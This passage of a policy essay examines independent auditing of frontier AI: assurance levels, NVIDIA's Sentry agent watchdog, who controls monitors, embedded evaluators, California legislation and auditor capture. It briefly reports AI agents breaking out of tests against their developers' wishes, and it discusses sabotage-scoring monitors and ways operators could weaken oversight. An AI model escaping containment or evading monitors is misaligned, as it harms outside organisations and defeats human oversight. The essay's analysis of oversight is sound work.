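The argument does hold for claims that people can state exactly. If a cryptographic proof is available, a customer can check whether a reply came from the model an auditor tested without trusting anyone's assurance. For less exact questions, hardware reduces how far a company must trust auditors with its secrets and how far the public must trust auditors to report accurately. It doesn't change who holds the five powers.

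### Where *Frontier AI Auditing* puts hardware

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Independence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through its public interface, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
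| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs | Waiting periods for staff who change sides, income from several clients |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any part of the company | Compromised monitoring equipment or hardware, collusion between several parties | Payment from someone other than the company |
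| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating, unknown flaws in cryptography | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for either of the higher levels.

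Hardware attestation appears only at AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible in January 2026 and possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. At that level, auditors would supplement attestation by destroying sample chips to look for tampering and by paying whistleblowers who revealed computing power that the company had not declared.

The independence requirements get stricter as the technology gets stronger, whereas under the substitution argument they should loosen. This makes sense because the higher levels are for cases where the company may be trying to deceive its auditors. A company willing to tamper with a chip might also put pressure on the people who read the chip's reports. An explicit assumption of AAL-3 is that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

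The paper sets out a "low-tech" and a "high-tech" path to the upper levels, and applies both to three problems. One is finding out whether a company is hiding something. The low-tech option is to reward whistleblowers, and the high-tech option is to account for the company's computing power and show how it trained each model. Another is protecting the company's secrets. The low-tech option is to vet the auditors and give each of them only part of the sensitive material, and the high-tech options are cryptography, a FlexHEG, or an AI model that summarises documents without the confidential details.

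The third problem is continuous monitoring. The low-tech answer is to place auditors inside the company with at least the access of ordinary employees, as the United States does at its largest banks and at nuclear power plants. The high-tech answer is a *data diode*, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. It could send a small, agreed amount of information out of a data centre, such as an hourly all-clear from a monitor, and an intruder couldn't use the same link to send commands in.

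An auditor program on the laboratory's own processors belongs to the high-tech path, but people on the low-tech path can fill most of its gaps. A technician who knows about an unlisted cluster can report it, and an embedded auditor can ask why a project isn't in the logs. Brundage and colleagues recommend piloting both paths. They think low-tech methods could support AAL-3 with what is available now, though these methods need so much vetting of people that they may not work on a large scale.

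### Who holds the powers over NVIDIA's platform

NVIDIA's Sentry is out of the agent's reach, but the host organisation holds nearly all of the five powers over it. The platform doesn't require an audit body. The operator writes the rules for Sentry and, as Biometric Update notes, for OpenShell. The records can go to the operator's existing security systems, according to the AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's technical post. NVIDIA writes the updates, but the operator decides when to install them and can switch the whole system off.

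Brundage and colleagues think even a company's internal audit department isn't independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Sentry, as NVIDIA offers it, is closer to a tool for such a department than to an outside auditor.

NVIDIA's stated purpose for its platform is to keep agents within limits set by the organisations that use them, Help Net Security reports. NVIDIA compares the platform to a web browser. It argues that the web became safe when browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages, without waiting for web developers to promise good behaviour. This is a good argument for containing agents. The agents that broke out of tests in 2026 did so against their developers' wishes and harmed outside organisations, so better containment would have protected both the public and the developers.

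The comparison is less helpful when the danger comes from the operator. A browser protects its user from a web page, and Sentry protects an operator from an agent. Neither is meant to protect other people from the user or the operator.

The US magazine Mother Jones objects to the platform's role in the political argument over regulating AI. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has called AI oversight an "engineering problem" that industry can largely handle without government. Given those remarks, the magazine argues that the company's safety proposals are in effect an alternative to regulation and a case for letting AI companies police themselves.

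That is an interpretation of Huang's remarks, and NVIDIA's own material differs from it somewhat. Huang said in his launch statement that the platform would bring public-sector organisations together with industry and researchers to agree on evaluation methods. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks governments to help pay for shared defences such as evaluation frameworks and attack simulators, and warns them against blanket restrictions on open models. NVIDIA therefore wants governments involved, mainly as partners and funders, but neither role would give a government any of the five powers over a company's monitor. The criticism is partly fair, because a legislator who accepted the platform as a reason not to require outside audits would leave those powers with the companies.

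Relying on NVIDIA as the only supplier creates a conflict of interest as well as the risk of a shared technical mistake. NVIDIA builds a BlueField-4 into every compute and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform, according to its post on the platform's security, so a customer gets the agent's CPU, the model's GPU and the watchdog's processor from one company. NVIDIA has a strong commercial reason to build a watchdog that stops rogue agents, because escapes are bad for sales, but it has much less reason to build one that its customers can't overrule, since they are the organisations that an outside auditor would examine.

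In NVIDIA's favour, few other companies have the detailed knowledge of the server needed for a watchdog on the agent's only path to its model. OpenShell is also open source and can run on Arm and Intel processors, so outsiders can at least inspect that layer and use it without NVIDIA's chips.

An audit body could in principle use the same hardware but hold the administrator's login for the DPU, sign the rules and receive its own copy of every alert. The laboratory would reasonably object that all its agents reach their models through that processor, so a mistake by the audit body could halt its work. One compromise would be to let the laboratory add restrictions on its own but require the audit body's signature to remove any. The laboratory could then stop its agents in an emergency, but it couldn't quietly exempt a project. NVIDIA has not announced such an arrangement.

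### What the pledges and laws ask for

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that frontier AI companies embed outside evaluators, partly so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in AI development. According to Krywko, the evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

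A report that described an unpatched flaw could help attackers, so Chiodo goes too far in saying that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". It is harder to settle who decides what counts as proprietary. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Brundage and colleagues would send such disputes to arbitration, so the company would not make the final decision.

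These terms govern what people may see and publish, but do not specify where the evaluators' software would run. That could matter as much as access to documents. METR's staff were free to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI controlled how fast their AI models could read the transcripts. An embedded evaluator who runs a monitor on the company's servers, under an account the company administers, would depend on the company in the same way.

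More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September that asked for more than Amodei's proposal. Jefferson Public Radio reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that the signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, and want each company to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. A second group could notice if the first had become too close to the company.

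California has gone furthest towards putting such requirements into law. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems for safety, and Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 813 in which a state commission would write the assessment standards and could suspend or remove auditors. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027.

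The same order asked a panel of experts whether the law should go further. One question was whether to make frontier companies house a verification organisation in their laboratories (TheWrap, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*).

The state published the panel's recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training and development as well as after release (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lost their independence. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

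One of the recommendations would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days. Another would let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The state would still rely on the company to recognise and report incidents, and to carry out a shutdown on its own machines. An auditor program that sent its alerts straight to the state would remove some of the company's discretion over reporting. It could also confirm that a model had stopped, at least on the servers where the program was running.

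CalMatters' list of the recommendations doesn't include a requirement for on-site auditors, and it doesn't cover where an auditor's software should run, who should administer the machine it runs on, or who should approve its updates. A company could therefore follow every recommendation on the list while its auditor's software ran on a server that the company completely controlled. From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills based on the report.

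The federal government has asked for less. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and NVIDIA, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company could stop cooperating with its auditor without breaking the law.

### Auditors who compete for clients

Licensing auditors may not make them independent if companies can still choose among them. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl criticises a proposal from the nonprofit Fathom under which a government would set safety standards and license verification organisations. Developers who chose to take part would hire one of these organisations and get some protection from lawsuits in return. Scholl expects the organisations to check only the legal minimum and compete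 on speed and price, since a stricter one would lose clients.

Scholl's main precedent is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an analyst refused to give one the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor. The US government had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten them. Scholl adds that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

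People in AI evaluation already describe a milder form of this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they must be careful if they want companies to let them back in.

Attestation does not stop an organisation from choosing a lenient auditor. Suppose two licensed audit bodies offer monitors that score each transcript from 0 to 1 for signs of sabotage. One monitor raises an alarm at 0.5 and the other at 0.9. A laboratory that wants fewer alarms would hire the second body, and its attestations would all be genuine because it would be running the monitor it claims to run.

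One response is to change who pays the auditor. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would end direct payment, but a laboratory that chooses its own auditor could still pick a lenient one. The state would also need to assign auditors, as California's panel suggests. The panel included Gillian Hadfield, and Scholl names her earlier work with Jack Clark of Anthropic as a forerunner of Fathom's proposal.

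Scholl anticipates this answer. He argues that if a government assigned auditors at random, they would have no reason to improve, though the proposal was meant to encourage such innovation. But a state could instead give more work to the audit bodies that perform best in tests they can't foresee. It could run every candidate's monitor on the same transcripts, some with planted sabotage, and compare the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest a related check, in which a second auditor repeats an audit with the same access. The rating agencies' mistakes became obvious only when borrowers stopped paying, whereas a state could compare auditor programs in an afternoon. Auditors would then compete on accuracy for the state's approval.

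This reply works better for auditor programs than for human judgement about a company's culture or management, which is much harder to score. The industry could also pressure the officials who set the tests, so Brundage and colleagues want people from outside both AI and auditing to hold a substantial share of the seats on any body that oversees auditors.

The small number of frontier companies makes the problem worse. Brundage and colleagues note that rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier companies would need at least seven of them, paying about the same, to keep each below 15%. A specialist auditor whose clients pay it directly will therefore probably depend heavily on at least one of them.
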